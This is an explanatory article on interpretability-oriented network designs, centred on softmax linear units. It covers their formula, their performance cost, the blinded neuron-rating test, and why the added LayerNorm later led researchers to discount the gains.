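# Neural network layers designed to be readable: softmax linear units, bilinear layers and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

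## Why the MLP layers of a transformer are hard to read

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, or weights. Engineers choose the layout, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a body of examples, but nobody writes down the resulting computation. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover the computation from the weights and from the numbers that pass through the network while it runs.

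Most interpretability researchers study networks as they are, but a few proposals change the network before training to make it easier to understand. They include softmax linear units (2022), bilinear layers (proposed for this purpose in 2023) and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (2024). All three modify or replace the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which researchers had struggled to analyze up to early 2022.

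### The transformer block

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has two main parts. The attention layer moves information between positions in the text. It has several heads, each of which computes how much every position should draw on the others and copies over a weighted sum of their information. The MLP layer, also called the feed-forward layer, then processes each position separately, using the same weights for every position.

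Both parts add their output to the vector they receive. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last block, one more matrix converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

The MLP layer is short enough to write on one line:

MLP(x) = W₂ · act(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

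The matrix W₁ expands the input x, the activation function "act" changes each resulting number, and W₂ maps them back to the input's original size. In the base model of Vaswani and colleagues, x has 512 coordinates and the expanded vector has 2,048, so each MLP layer has about 2.1 million weights.

Their activation function was ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Many later transformers use GeLU, which Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016). GeLU multiplies a number z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Large positive inputs pass through almost unchanged, large negative ones almost vanish, and the curve bends smoothly near zero, where ReLU has a corner. For example, GeLU(1) is about 0.84 and GeLU(−1) is about −0.16. A close approximation is z times a sigmoid (an S-shaped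 curve from 0 to 1) of 1.702z. Hendrycks and Gimpel recommended GeLU for its accuracy and did not compare the functions for readability. On the CIFAR-10 image set, for instance, their network had a median error of 7.89% with GeLU and 8.16% with ReLU.

The layer needs a nonlinear function between W₁ and W₂. Without one, the two matrices would multiply into a single matrix, and the layer could compute only a linear map.

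Blocks also contain LayerNorm, which subtracts a vector's mean, rescales the vector to a fixed spread, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate. Because of the rescaling, doubling the input vector does not change the output. Most of LayerNorm does not make the network harder to analyse, since the subtraction and the learned scale and shift can be merged into neighbouring matrices. The division by the spread cannot be merged, because the spread differs from input to input.

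### What worked for attention and failed for MLP layers

Elhage and colleagues began with transformers whose MLP layers they had removed. In a one-layer model, once the attention pattern is fixed, everything between the input tokens and the output scores is matrix multiplication. One can multiply out the matrices and write the model as the sum of a direct path from the current token to the next and one path through each attention head.

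Each head can then be described without its intermediate activations, using two tables that each have a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. One table shows how strongly the current token attends to any earlier token, and the other shows which next tokens become more likely as a result.

The tables can also be used to predict mistakes. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because it stores attention and output separately. The researchers often found errors of this type in the weights. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one table has 2.5 billion entries. The researchers compared their understanding of the model to understanding a giant linear regression, whose algorithm isn't mysterious but is too large for anyone to hold in mind.

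With an MLP layer added back, we can no longer multiply the weight matrices straight through, because the activation function comes between them. Suppose the word "bank" contributes +2 to a ReLU neuron and the word "river" contributes −3. The neuron outputs 2 with "bank" alone and 0 with both words, the same as with "river" alone. The effect of a word now depends on the neuron's other inputs, so a table can't list it as a fixed number. W₁ still shows what raises or lowers each neuron, and in the last layer W₂ shows which next tokens each neuron promotes, but the analyst now also has to know what the neuron between them stands for.

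*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) explains this by comparing a neural network to software. The parameters are like a compiled program and the activations are like its variables. A line of code makes sense only to someone who knows what the variables mean. Attention-only models were a special case in which the variables could be eliminated.

MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention heads interact with them, so Elhage and colleagues estimated in the 2021 paper that their method could account for less than a third of the parameters in an ordinary model. It could not explain even a transformer with a single block and a ReLU MLP layer. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) still called such a model "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand" in *Towards Monosemanticity*.

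### Neurons that respond to several things

Attempts to work out what the variables mean usually start from the assumption that a network represents features, which are properties of the input, such as "this text is in German", that usually correspond to directions in the space of activations. Researchers admit that this definition is loose. They hope that the directions coincide with individual coordinates, which they could then label one by one.

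The coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary, because one could rotate all its vectors, rotate every adjoining matrix to compensate, and get exactly the same outputs. There is therefore no reason to expect individual coordinates to be meaningful. Inside an MLP layer, however, the activation function works on one coordinate at a time, so its result depends on the choice of axes. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by a quarter turn, it becomes (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Interpretability researchers say such a layer has a privileged basis, and they call its coordinates neurons.

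A privileged basis makes it plausible that features line up with neurons. Many do in image models, but most do not in language models. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while a neuron that responds to only one feature is called monosemantic. Some apparently polysemantic neurons may track a single property that people have not recognised, but a mixture is the simpler explanation for a neuron that responds to both citations and Korean text.

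The leading account of why networks would mix features is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has neurons, as overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that this does happen in tiny networks trained on artificial data. For three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle: A points along (1, 0), B along (−0.5, 0.87) and C along (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction and applies ReLU. If a feature that is present has the value 1, and there is no bias term, the outcomes are these:

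| Features present | Stored vector | Readout of A, B, C before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is recovered exactly, two active at once are each recovered at half strength, and three cancel out. This effect of features on each other is called interference.

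The triangle works better when features rarely occur together. If each feature is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, more than one is present in only 0.7% of inputs. The triangle's average squared error is then about 0.004 per input, compared with 0.05 for a network that gives A and B a dimension each and drops C. If all three features were always present, the triangle's error would be 3, compared with 1 for the other network.

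Without the ReLU, the −0.5 readings would remain, and the triangle's error in the rare-feature case would rise to about 0.08, which is worse than dropping C. This agrees with a general result, cited by Elhage and colleagues in the toy-model paper, that a purely linear network never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions.

In the triangle, neither coordinate corresponds to a single feature. The first coordinate is 0.5 when A and B are both present, and also when A alone is present at half strength, so someone who inspects only that coordinate can't tell the two cases apart. The toy results make it plausible that large language models work like this, but don't establish it. If large models do work this way, polysemantic neurons are a by-product of something that lowers the loss, and we should expect removing them to raise it.

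### Decoding the network or redesigning it

One response is to leave the network alone and disentangle its activations afterwards. The main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Each d is the direction of one learned feature, and each f(x) measures how strongly that feature is present. An encoder (a linear map followed by ReLU) computes the f values. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the sum of the f values, and the second penalty keeps most of them at zero. Bricken and colleagues trained such autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features.

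The method is attractive mainly because the original model loses no capability, and by mid-2024 researchers were applying it to models with billions of parameters. However, the dictionary only approximates the layer, and training it has known failure modes. Barez and colleagues list dead features, duplicated features and instability across random seeds among them.

The other response is to choose a network architecture that is easier to reverse engineer. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues compare this to programs, which are easier to reverse engineer when they run on a processor with suitable instructions. They argue that many architectures may perform about equally well but differ greatly in how easy they are to understand. If so, researchers could pick the readable ones and advocate for them.

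This only works if the designs perform about equally well. Readability is trivial to get if performance doesn't matter, since one could replace every network with a linear regression, as the same paper points out. Training a frontier model already cost millions of dollars in 2022, and a company that adopted a less efficient design would have to spend millions more to reach the same performance. The paper says this would be "a tough sell", which seems right. A weak but readable model would leave the deployed models as opaque as before, though it could still have some use in research. In the toy-model paper, Elhage and colleagues suggest that a network free of superposition could supply known features for testing methods of decoding ordinary networks.

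A year later, Bricken and colleagues at the same company raised a more basic objection. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and found that neurons could still be polysemantic. To explain this, they give the example of a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each followed by its own next token. Language models train on cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the model gives more probability to the correct next token. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model can give the correct token full probability in a quarter of cases but has to split probability evenly among three tokens in the rest, for an average loss of about 0.82. If the neuron responds to the first two features, the model always splits probability between two tokens and the loss is about 0.69,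 so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

They conclude from this that no change of architecture will produce a fully monosemantic language model. The example is extreme, with one neuron for four features, and it doesn't show how much a design might increase monosemanticity without making it complete. The argument also applies only to designs that rely on individual neurons being readable.

Softmax linear units are meant to make neurons easier to read. They replace GeLU with a function in which large activations suppress small ones, which favours features that have a neuron to themselves. Bilinear layers have no element-wise nonlinearity and multiply two linear maps of the input together. This lets researchers try the approach that had worked for attention, which is to read the computation from the weights without first naming every neuron. Superposition may still be a problem for bilinear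 layers. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argue in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that it affects weights too, and call this a central issue for anyone who wants to explain a model's behaviour in general and not just on one example. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks put a learned function of one variable on every connection, and a person can plot each function as a curve and read it.

Each of these designs raises two questions. The first is how far it falls short of a standard network in loss, benchmark scores or speed, or how much larger it must be to match one. The second is whether it is really readable. The toy models gave a reason to doubt this, because some of their neurons gave a large weight to one feature and small weights to others. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations came from the main feature, but its weaker ones came from a mixture, so anyone who looked only at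 the strongest would have thought it represented a single feature.

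## Softmax linear units: the 2022 design, its cost and the blinded test

The softmax linear unit (SoLU) is an activation function that Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in June 2022 to try to get more neurons that respond to a single feature. They changed only the function between W₁ and W₂, and kept the attention layers, weight matrices and training settings of the company's standard models.

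### From GeLU to SoLU

GeLU multiplies each number z by approximately sigmoid(1.7z). The sigmoid of z is eᶻ / (eᶻ + 1), and because 1 equals e⁰, the formula in effect compares z with a fixed value of 0. Softmax extends this comparison to a whole list of numbers. It computes eᶻ for every number z in the list and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. In a list containing only z and 0, the weight of z is sigmoid(z).

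Elhage and colleagues dropped the factor of 1.7 and replaced the sigmoid with a softmax over all the neurons in the layer:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

For a single neuron i in a layer of n neurons, this means

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + … + exp(xₙ))

Hendrycks and Gimpel loosely described GeLU as scaling an input by how much greater it is than other inputs. GeLU compares its input with a fixed normal distribution, so those other inputs are hypothetical. In SoLU they are the other neurons in the layer, and raising any one of them increases the sum that divides all the rest.

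Three examples with four neurons, which the SoLU paper gives in rounded form, show the effect:

| Input | After GeLU | After SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4.00, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (4.00, 0.84, 4.00, 0.84) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.84, 0.84, 0.84, 0.84) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |

In the top row, e⁴ is about 54.6 and e⁰ is 1, so the active neuron gets a weight of 54.6 / 57.6, or 0.948, and keeps 3.79 of its 4. In the middle row, the exponentials sum to 114.6, so each 4 gets a weight of 0.476 and each 1 gets 0.024. SoLU raises the ratio of the large values to the small ones from 4 to about 80. In the bottom row all four neurons get the same weight, so each keeps a quarter of its value.

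SoLU should favour features that have their own neuron, because it passes them to the rest of the network at almost full strength and weakens features spread over several neurons. For example, the vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4, but SoLU shortens the first, which lies along a single neuron, to 3.79 and the second, which is spread evenly over four, to 1.

The SoLU paper calls the suppression of small activations by large ones lateral inhibition, a neuroscience term for active cells dampening their neighbours. SoLU's output also grows faster than its input. With the other three neurons at 0, an input of 1 gives 0.48 and an input of 2 gives 1.42, so doubling the input roughly triples the output. This growth also favours concentrating a feature in one neuron during training.

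SoLU can shrink values much more in a real layer than in the four-neuron example. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes the family of transformers used as the baseline for SoLU. In the model with 810 million parameters, each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons. If one neuron is at 4 and all the others are at 0, the others add 8,191 to the softmax's denominator, and the active neuron's output is about 0.03. The neuron would have to reach about 9 to keep half its value. Training can produce inputs that large, but SoLU may shrink a layer's whole output, and by very different amounts from one input to the next.

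### What SoLU cost

In preliminary experiments, SoLU on its own seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed like standard models 30–50% smaller, and larger models lost more performance.

Comparisons of this kind rely on scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that when neither data nor training time is the bottleneck, the loss L of a transformer with N parameters follows a power law:

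L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076

Here N₀ is a constant that depends on the vocabulary and the way of splitting text into tokens. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. To find the effective size of a redesigned model, one runs the law backwards and asks how large a standard model would have to be to reach the same loss:

effective size = N · (standard model's loss / redesigned model's loss)^(1/0.076)

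The SoLU paper illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose a standard model with 1 billion parameters has a loss of 2.3 and one with 2 billion has a loss of 2.1. A SoLU model with 1 billion parameters and a loss of 2.1 would then have an effective size of 2 billion parameters, twice its real size.

The exponent 1/0.076 is about 13, so a 1% difference in loss corresponds to a difference of about 14% in size. By the numbers from Kaplan and colleagues, a model that performs as if it were 30–50% smaller has a loss about 3–5% higher than an ordinary model of its size, and making up for that would take a model 1.4 to 2 times as large. Those numbers come from other models and other data, so they are only a rough guide here.

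Elhage and colleagues point out that the superposition hypothesis predicts such a penalty. A more mundane explanation would be that SoLU's outputs are badly scaled, which makes the network harder to train. They had this possibility in mind when they added a LayerNorm directly after SoLU, so that the layer now computed

f(x) = LayerNorm(x · softmax(x))

The added LayerNorm removed the penalty. For models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters, the effective size stayed between 0.95 and 1.05 times the real size, and for the largest model it was 1.01 times. In most cases the loss differed by no more than about 0.01 nats (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms), out of a total of 1.6 to 3 nats. The power law above gives nearly the same figure. The SoLU paper describes all these differences as probably noise.

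At least part of this recovery probably came from features that SoLU had suppressed and LayerNorm had enlarged again, as the researchers came to believe. The comparison may also have favored SoLU, because the SoLU models had an extra LayerNorm that the standard models lacked, and an extra LayerNorm may improve a transformer whatever its activation function. *NormFormer* (Shleifer, Weston and Ott, 2021) added a LayerNorm after the first linear map of each MLP layer and two other normalizing operations to each block. A model with 1.3 billion parameters then matched its baseline 24% faster, though this result doesn't isolate the contribution of the LayerNorm in the MLP layer. The published loss curves compare SoLU only with the plain baseline. A standard model with the same extra LayerNorm would have been a fairer comparison, and SoLU might have performed slightly worse against it.

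A similar overall loss can also hide weaknesses in particular skills, so the researchers ran seven further tests. These covered predicting the last word of a passage (Lambada), science questions (ARC and OpenBookQA), trivia (TriviaQA), exam questions from many academic subjects (MMLU), picking the plausible continuation of a text (HellaSwag), and arithmetic. SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and standard models at trivia. On the other tests the two were close, and neither was consistently ahead. The researchers reused the standard models' training settings without tuning them for SoLU, so if anything the comparison probably understates how well SoLU can do.

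SoLU slowed training by less than 1%, because a softmax over the neurons takes little time compared with the large matrix multiplications. In principle, training with x · exp(x) and switching to SoLU afterwards could avoid even this slowdown. LayerNorm's output doesn't depend on the overall size of its input, so when LayerNorm follows SoLU, dividing by the softmax's sum makes no difference. In the larger models, the researchers split each MLP layer across several processors and computed the softmax and LayerNorm separately for each processor's share of the neurons. In informal experiments, this had no substantial effect on performance or interpretability.

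In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) examined whether SoLU and GeLU models carry the same information from layer to layer, which the measurements above don't show. They used small open models of three and four layers (9.4 million and 13 million parameters), and fed the output of one model's early layers through a trained linear map into the later layers of another. At every layer they considered, the loss was higher when a SoLU model supplied the early layers and a GeLU model the later ones than the other way round. They conjecture that SoLU reduces the layers' capacity in a way that ordinary benchmarks don't easily reveal.

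In their control runs, joining a SoLU model to itself worked better than joining a GeLU model to itself, so the result may instead arise because it is easier to feed information into the later layers of a SoLU model. Brown and colleagues also warn that results from models this small may not carry over to much larger ones. I would treat the result as a reason to doubt that SoLU fully preserves performance, but not as a measurement of how much performance it loses.

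### The blinded test

To test whether SoLU neurons were easier to read, Elhage and colleagues compared SoLU and standard models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. The four larger sizes have about 810 million, 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. They picked 60 neurons at random from each model, 600 in total. They took another 60 from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU, to separate the effects of the two changes.

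Three of the authors, Nelson Elhage, Tristan Hume and Dario Amodei, rated the 660 neurons. They saw the neurons in random order and did not know which model each one came from. For each neuron, they read about 20 text snippets, each a few paragraphs long, containing tokens that strongly activated it. Red shading marked how strongly the neuron responded to each token. A neuron counted as interpretable if, after one to two minutes, the rater judged that a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase relating to music, explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

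The researchers deliberately set this low bar so that they could cover many neurons. Earlier work on an image model had devoted two papers and seven lines of evidence to a handful of neurons. With only a quick look, a rater may miss a pattern that would have emerged with more time, or accept one that closer study would refute. The snippets also contained few counterexamples. If a neuron responds to jazz but not to other music, a rater who sees 20 snippets about jazz has little chance of telling whether it responds to jazz or to music in general.

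In models of 1 to 40 layers, raters found about 35% of neurons interpretable in the standard models and about 60% in the SoLU models. At 64 layers, the figures were 33% and 42%. The 16-layer model with only the extra LayerNorm scored about halfway between the standard and SoLU models.

How much of this could be luck in the choice of neurons? If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference between two random samples of 60 is

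√( p₁(1 − p₁)/60 + p₂(1 − p₂)/60 )

With rates of 0.35 and 0.60, the standard error of the gap is 0.088, or about 9 percentage points. By convention, a gap should be about twice its standard error before one rules out chance.

| Comparison | Rates | Gap in points | Gap divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU and standard, at each size from 1 to 40 layers | about 60% and 35% | about 25 | 2.8 |
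| SoLU and standard, 64 layers | 42% and 33% | 9 | 1.0 |
| LayerNorm only and standard, 16 layers | about 47% and 35% | 12–13 | 1.4 |
| SoLU and LayerNorm only, 16 layers | about 60% and 47% | 12–13 | 1.4 |

Only the gaps of 25 points pass. They are consistent across four sizes. Pooling the 240 neurons on each side lowers the standard error to 4.4 points, and the gap is more than five times that, so chance in the selection of neurons is not a plausible explanation.

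The result at 64 layers is much weaker. In samples of 60 neurons, 42% and 33% are about 25 and 20 neurons, so the gain is only about five neurons. The true gap could plausibly be anything from slightly negative to about 26 points. The SoLU paper describes a sharp drop in the benefit at around 50 billion parameters, but this is also uncertain, because the gain fell by 16 points, from 25 to 9, with a standard error of about 10. The fall in the SoLU models' own rate, from 60% to 42%, is clearer, at about 2.5 times its standard error.

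If the drop is real, nobody knows why. The researchers suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater is less likely to recognise in a minute or two, and their impression of the 64-layer model fits this. However, harder concepts should have lowered the standard models' rate too, and it barely fell between 40 and 64 layers. The other suggestion is that something about training very deep models weakens SoLU's effect. The benefit was smallest in the model closest to those companies were deploying at the time.

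The control with only LayerNorm is just as hard to interpret. At face value, LayerNorm produced half of the improvement and SoLU the other half, but the sample was 60 neurons from a single model, so LayerNorm could account for nearly all of the improvement or none of it.

The sampling error covers only the choice of neurons, but the raters also varied. All three rated about 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable, but one rated only about 20% of standard neurons interpretable, compared with about 40% for the other two, and so found a much larger effect. When the raters discussed this after the unblinding, it seemed that this person had been stricter and less willing to overlook small activations. SoLU pushes small activations towards zero, so its snippets presumably had less faint shading for a strict rater to object to. The difference in shading might also have given the raters a hint about which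 model they were looking at, despite the blinding. Elhage and colleagues have since become more pessimistic about the measure itself, because a neuron's strongest activations turned out to be a poor guide to its weaker ones.

The test therefore supports only the claim that, in models of up to 13 billion parameters, SoLU together with LayerNorm raised the share of neurons that appear to have a single meaning when someone looks quickly at their strongest activations.

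### What the neurons respond to

The researchers also explored the SoLU models more freely, and say they had been unable to find most of what they describe before they had these models. Their search was not systematic and they did not repeat it on standard models, so the neurons below are selected examples.

The best-supported interpretations of neurons come from the one-layer model. Because that model has only one block, multiplying a neuron's column of W₂ by the final matrix gives the neuron's whole effect on every token's score, apart from LayerNorm's rescaling. A researcher can therefore guess a neuron's meaning from the texts that activate it and then check the guess against the weights, which are a separate source of evidence.

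One neuron, for example, responds to base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits that often appears in web addresses. If this reading is right, the neuron should make the model more likely to predict base64. Its output weights do raise the scores of tokens that look like random mixed-case strings, and they lower the scores of tokens for ordinary English words. The neuron therefore amounts to a rule that the model predicts more base64 when it is already in base64 text. Other neurons in the same model respond to text in capitals, or to a number followed by a comma, as in large numbers.

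In the larger models, the kind of neuron depends on the depth of the layer. Many neurons in the early layers put words back together that the tokenizer had split. One responds to the token "ing" when it follows "Trend", and so represents the word "Trending". Others distinguish between uses of the same token. One neuron responds to "die" in German, another in Dutch and a third in Afrikaans, and none of them responds to the English verb. Separate neurons also respond to the character "<" in Python code, chat logs and web pages. Elhage and colleagues call this work "de-tokenization". They think SoLU helped most in the early layers, because they had made almost no progress there with standard models despite considerable effort.

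Neurons in the late layers do the reverse. The tokenizer splits "stragglers" into "st", "rag" and "glers", so the model has to write the word in pieces. One neuron in the last layer responds to "st" and raises the probability of "rag". Another responds to "n" and raises the probability of "app", which helps the model write "nappies". In effect, each of these neurons adds an entry to the model's output vocabulary that is available only in certain contexts.

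The middle layers contain more abstract neurons. One responds to numbers, written as digits or words, but only when they refer to a number of people. Another seems to help the model read columns in plain-text tables.

The researchers also noticed that a neuron in a small model sometimes corresponds to several neurons in a larger one. For instance, a neuron for hexadecimal (base-16) numbers was replaced by separate neurons for individual characters, such as a "3" within a hexadecimal number. Many neurons in early layers also fit the template "token X in language Y", so a person could describe them as a group.

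Some shortcut of this kind is necessary because there are too many neurons to inspect individually. The dimensions that Askell and colleagues give for their largest model imply about 2.1 million MLP neurons, which would take 35,000 to 70,000 hours to inspect once at one to two minutes each. Elhage and colleagues concede that even a complete list of neuron meanings would not make the whole model understandable without some further way of organising it.

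Some later researchers who tried to automate the reading of neurons chose SoLU models because their neurons were supposed to be easier to read. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) describes an algorithm that builds a graph of the token sequences that activate a neuron. The paper tests it on an open six-layer SoLU model with 3,072 neurons per MLP layer, about 18,000 in total. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, the approach works only for SoLU transformers, which are still uncommon, and fails on the more complex neurons in the later layers of large models.

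## Why the gains from softmax linear units were later discounted

Elhage and colleagues doubted SoLU from the start because they suspected that the extra LayerNorm let back in features that were spread over several neurons. They later lost confidence in their rating method too, and by October 2023 a group at Anthropic that included several of them had turned to sparse autoencoders.

### What LayerNorm does to SoLU

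SoLU divides every neuron's value by the same number S, the sum of exp(xⱼ) over all neurons in the layer:

SoLU(x) = x · exp(x) / S

Multiplying a vector v by a positive constant c also multiplies its mean and standard deviation by c, so the constant cancels in LayerNorm:

LN(cv) = (cv − c · mean(v)) / (c · std(v)) = LN(v)

Setting v = x · exp(x) and c = 1/S gives

LN(x · softmax(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

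The softmax's division therefore has no effect on anything the network computes afterwards. That division was what had weakened features spread over several neurons. Three inputs of four neurons show what happens without it:

| Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| (4, −4, 4, −4) | (2.00, 0.00, 2.00, 0.00) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
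| (2, 0, 0, 0) | (1.42, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |

In the top row, the SoLU values have a mean of 0.19 and each lies 0.25 from it, so LayerNorm turns them into 1 and −1. In the middle row, the mean is 1 and each value lies 1 from it, so LayerNorm gives the same result. The peak after SoLU is more than four times as high in the middle row as in the top row, but the rest of the network receives identical vectors.

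The bottom row represents a feature that has its own neuron. Its input has length 2, the same as (1, −1, 1, −1). SoLU shortens it to 1.42 but shortens the spread-out vector to 0.63, which is the advantage the designers wanted. LayerNorm then removes this advantage by stretching both to length 2.

Some of the design still works because x · exp(x) grows much faster than its input, and one very large value raises the standard deviation by which LayerNorm divides all the others. Large activations therefore still suppress smaller ones, but a feature spread across several neurons is suppressed only when a strong single-neuron feature is present at the same time.

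### Two tiers of features

This led Elhage and colleagues to suggest that a SoLU layer has two kinds of features. Some align with single neurons and dominate the layer whenever they are present. The rest are spread over several neurons and have a large effect only when no feature of the first kind is active, because LayerNorm then scales up what SoLU had suppressed.

For example, suppose that feature A activates only the first of four neurons, while feature B activates the second and third equally. With B alone, the input is (0, 1, 1, 0), and SoLU followed by LayerNorm gives (−1, 1, 1, −1). B's neurons are 2 above the unused fourth neuron. If A is also present at strength 4, the input is (4, 1, 1, 0) and the output is (1.73, −0.57, −0.57, −0.60). B's neurons are now only 0.03 above the fourth, so B has almost disappeared.

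To look for the second tier, the researchers collected text examples from the whole range of a neuron's activations and compared the values before and after LayerNorm. For neurons that had seemed interpretable, many more examples did not fit the neuron's apparent meaning after LayerNorm than before it, especially when the neuron was only slightly active.

One researcher then examined a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", particularly when they describe parts of the body. He sorted around a thousand examples by whether they fit this description. Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to either word after LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and covered a single neuron, and he knew which examples came from before LayerNorm and which from after. The researchers acknowledged this could have biased the result, but thought the effect too striking to dismiss.

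The check suggests that LayerNorm enlarges unrelated activations, but it doesn't show that the network uses them. They could be noise that W₂ mostly filters out. One could set them to zero and measure how much the loss rises, but the SoLU paper reports no such experiment. The evidence that they matter is indirect. SoLU models performed like much smaller models until the extra LayerNorm was added. Elhage and colleagues call this circumstantial evidence for superposition, which is fair, since an extra LayerNorm may also improve training for unrelated reasons.

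The raters in the blinded test saw the values before LayerNorm, while later layers receive the values after it. In the table above, a rater would see a neuron at 0.44 on one text and at 2.0 on another, although the network treats the two alike. Someone who reads only the values before LayerNorm could overlook the second tier and conclude that they understood the whole layer. The researchers suspected that these hidden features were harder to study than those in an ordinary model, and that the model's low loss depended on them.

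They still considered SoLU an improvement, because they now understood many more features than before, including some in the first MLP layer. This is a reasonable argument if the aim is to learn what kinds of features language models contain. The base64 neuron from the one-layer model, for example, is informative even if other features in its layer are hidden. The argument is weak for showing that a model contains no other features, since SoLU makes the remaining ones harder to see.

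Barez and colleagues conclude more generally that constraining one part of a network may leave its incentive to compress features intact, and training can then get around the constraint elsewhere. They take this as a reason to constrain the whole network at once, for example by training it with sparse weights, so that most connections are absent.

### The trouble with looking at the strongest examples

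After publication, Elhage and colleagues added a warning that their rating method relies on a neuron's top examples, which show only whether the neuron is monosemantic when it fires strongly. They had hoped this would usually indicate whether it was monosemantic in general, but further experiments made them less optimistic, at least for designs that aim to make large activations monosemantic. They now think the measure is probably a poor guide for experiments with architectures.

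Such a design can make a neuron look easier to interpret without changing which features it mixes. Suppose a neuron receives an input of 4 from its main feature and 1.2 from an unrelated one. GeLU turns these into 4.0 and 1.06, so the unrelated feature appears at about a quarter of the main one's strength. The function x · exp(x) turns them into 218 and 4.0, which reduces the unrelated feature to less than 2% of the main one. In a layer with thousands of neurons, the softmax divides both by nearly the same number, so this ratio hardly changes. The neuron combines the same two features in both cases, but a rater looking at shaded text would notice the second feature only with GeLU.

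Looking only at a neuron's strongest activations can also make it seem less interpretable than it is. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) examined neurons in OLMo-7B, an ordinary language model with gated neurons. Each of these multiplies two numbers, either of which can be positive or negative. One neuron in the last layer has output weights related to the word "again". When both of its numbers were positive, the researchers found no obvious pattern, and the two strongest activations fell on "door" and on the end of "volcanoes". When both were negative, the activations were much smaller, so a list of the strongest would have left them out, but they were easy to interpret. They often occurred where "again" was a plausible next word, such as after "once".

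In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic researchers therefore looked at examples from the full range of activations. The blinded test of SoLU has no such data, so it doesn't show how much of the gain would remain under this stricter standard.

### Independent work on open SoLU models

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the SoLU paper, later released small SoLU models for other researchers to study. The most extensive study of these models' neurons is *Neuron to Graph*. For each neuron in a six-layer model, the researchers took the 20 texts that activated it most strongly and gave ten of them to their algorithm. The algorithm cut each text down to the words needed to activate the neuron, tried substitutes for the important words, and combined the results into a graph of token sequences.

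They then used the F1 score to measure how well the graph predicted where the neuron would reach at least half its maximum activation in the other ten texts. The score is 1 when the graph predicts every strong activation with no false alarms. The average fell from 0.68 in the first layer to 0.37 in the last. In the last layer, the graphs predicted 68% of the strong activations, but most of their predictions were false alarms. The researchers attribute this to later neurons responding to more abstract concepts, which are hard to capture with a list of exact tokens.

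Some neurons in SoLU models are still polysemantic. One neuron's graph had three unconnected parts: a Dutch phrase around "de betrokken", the English phrase "a fun, over the top", and the Swedish "kollegers berättigade". All three came from the examples that activated the neuron most strongly and variations of those examples, so this neuron is polysemantic even in the activation range where SoLU should help most.

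The study did not include a GeLU model, so it can't show whether SoLU made the neurons easier to read than GeLU would have. The researchers expected their method to do worse on ordinary transformers but had not tried it. They also drew their test texts from the same top 20, so they did not examine weaker activations either.

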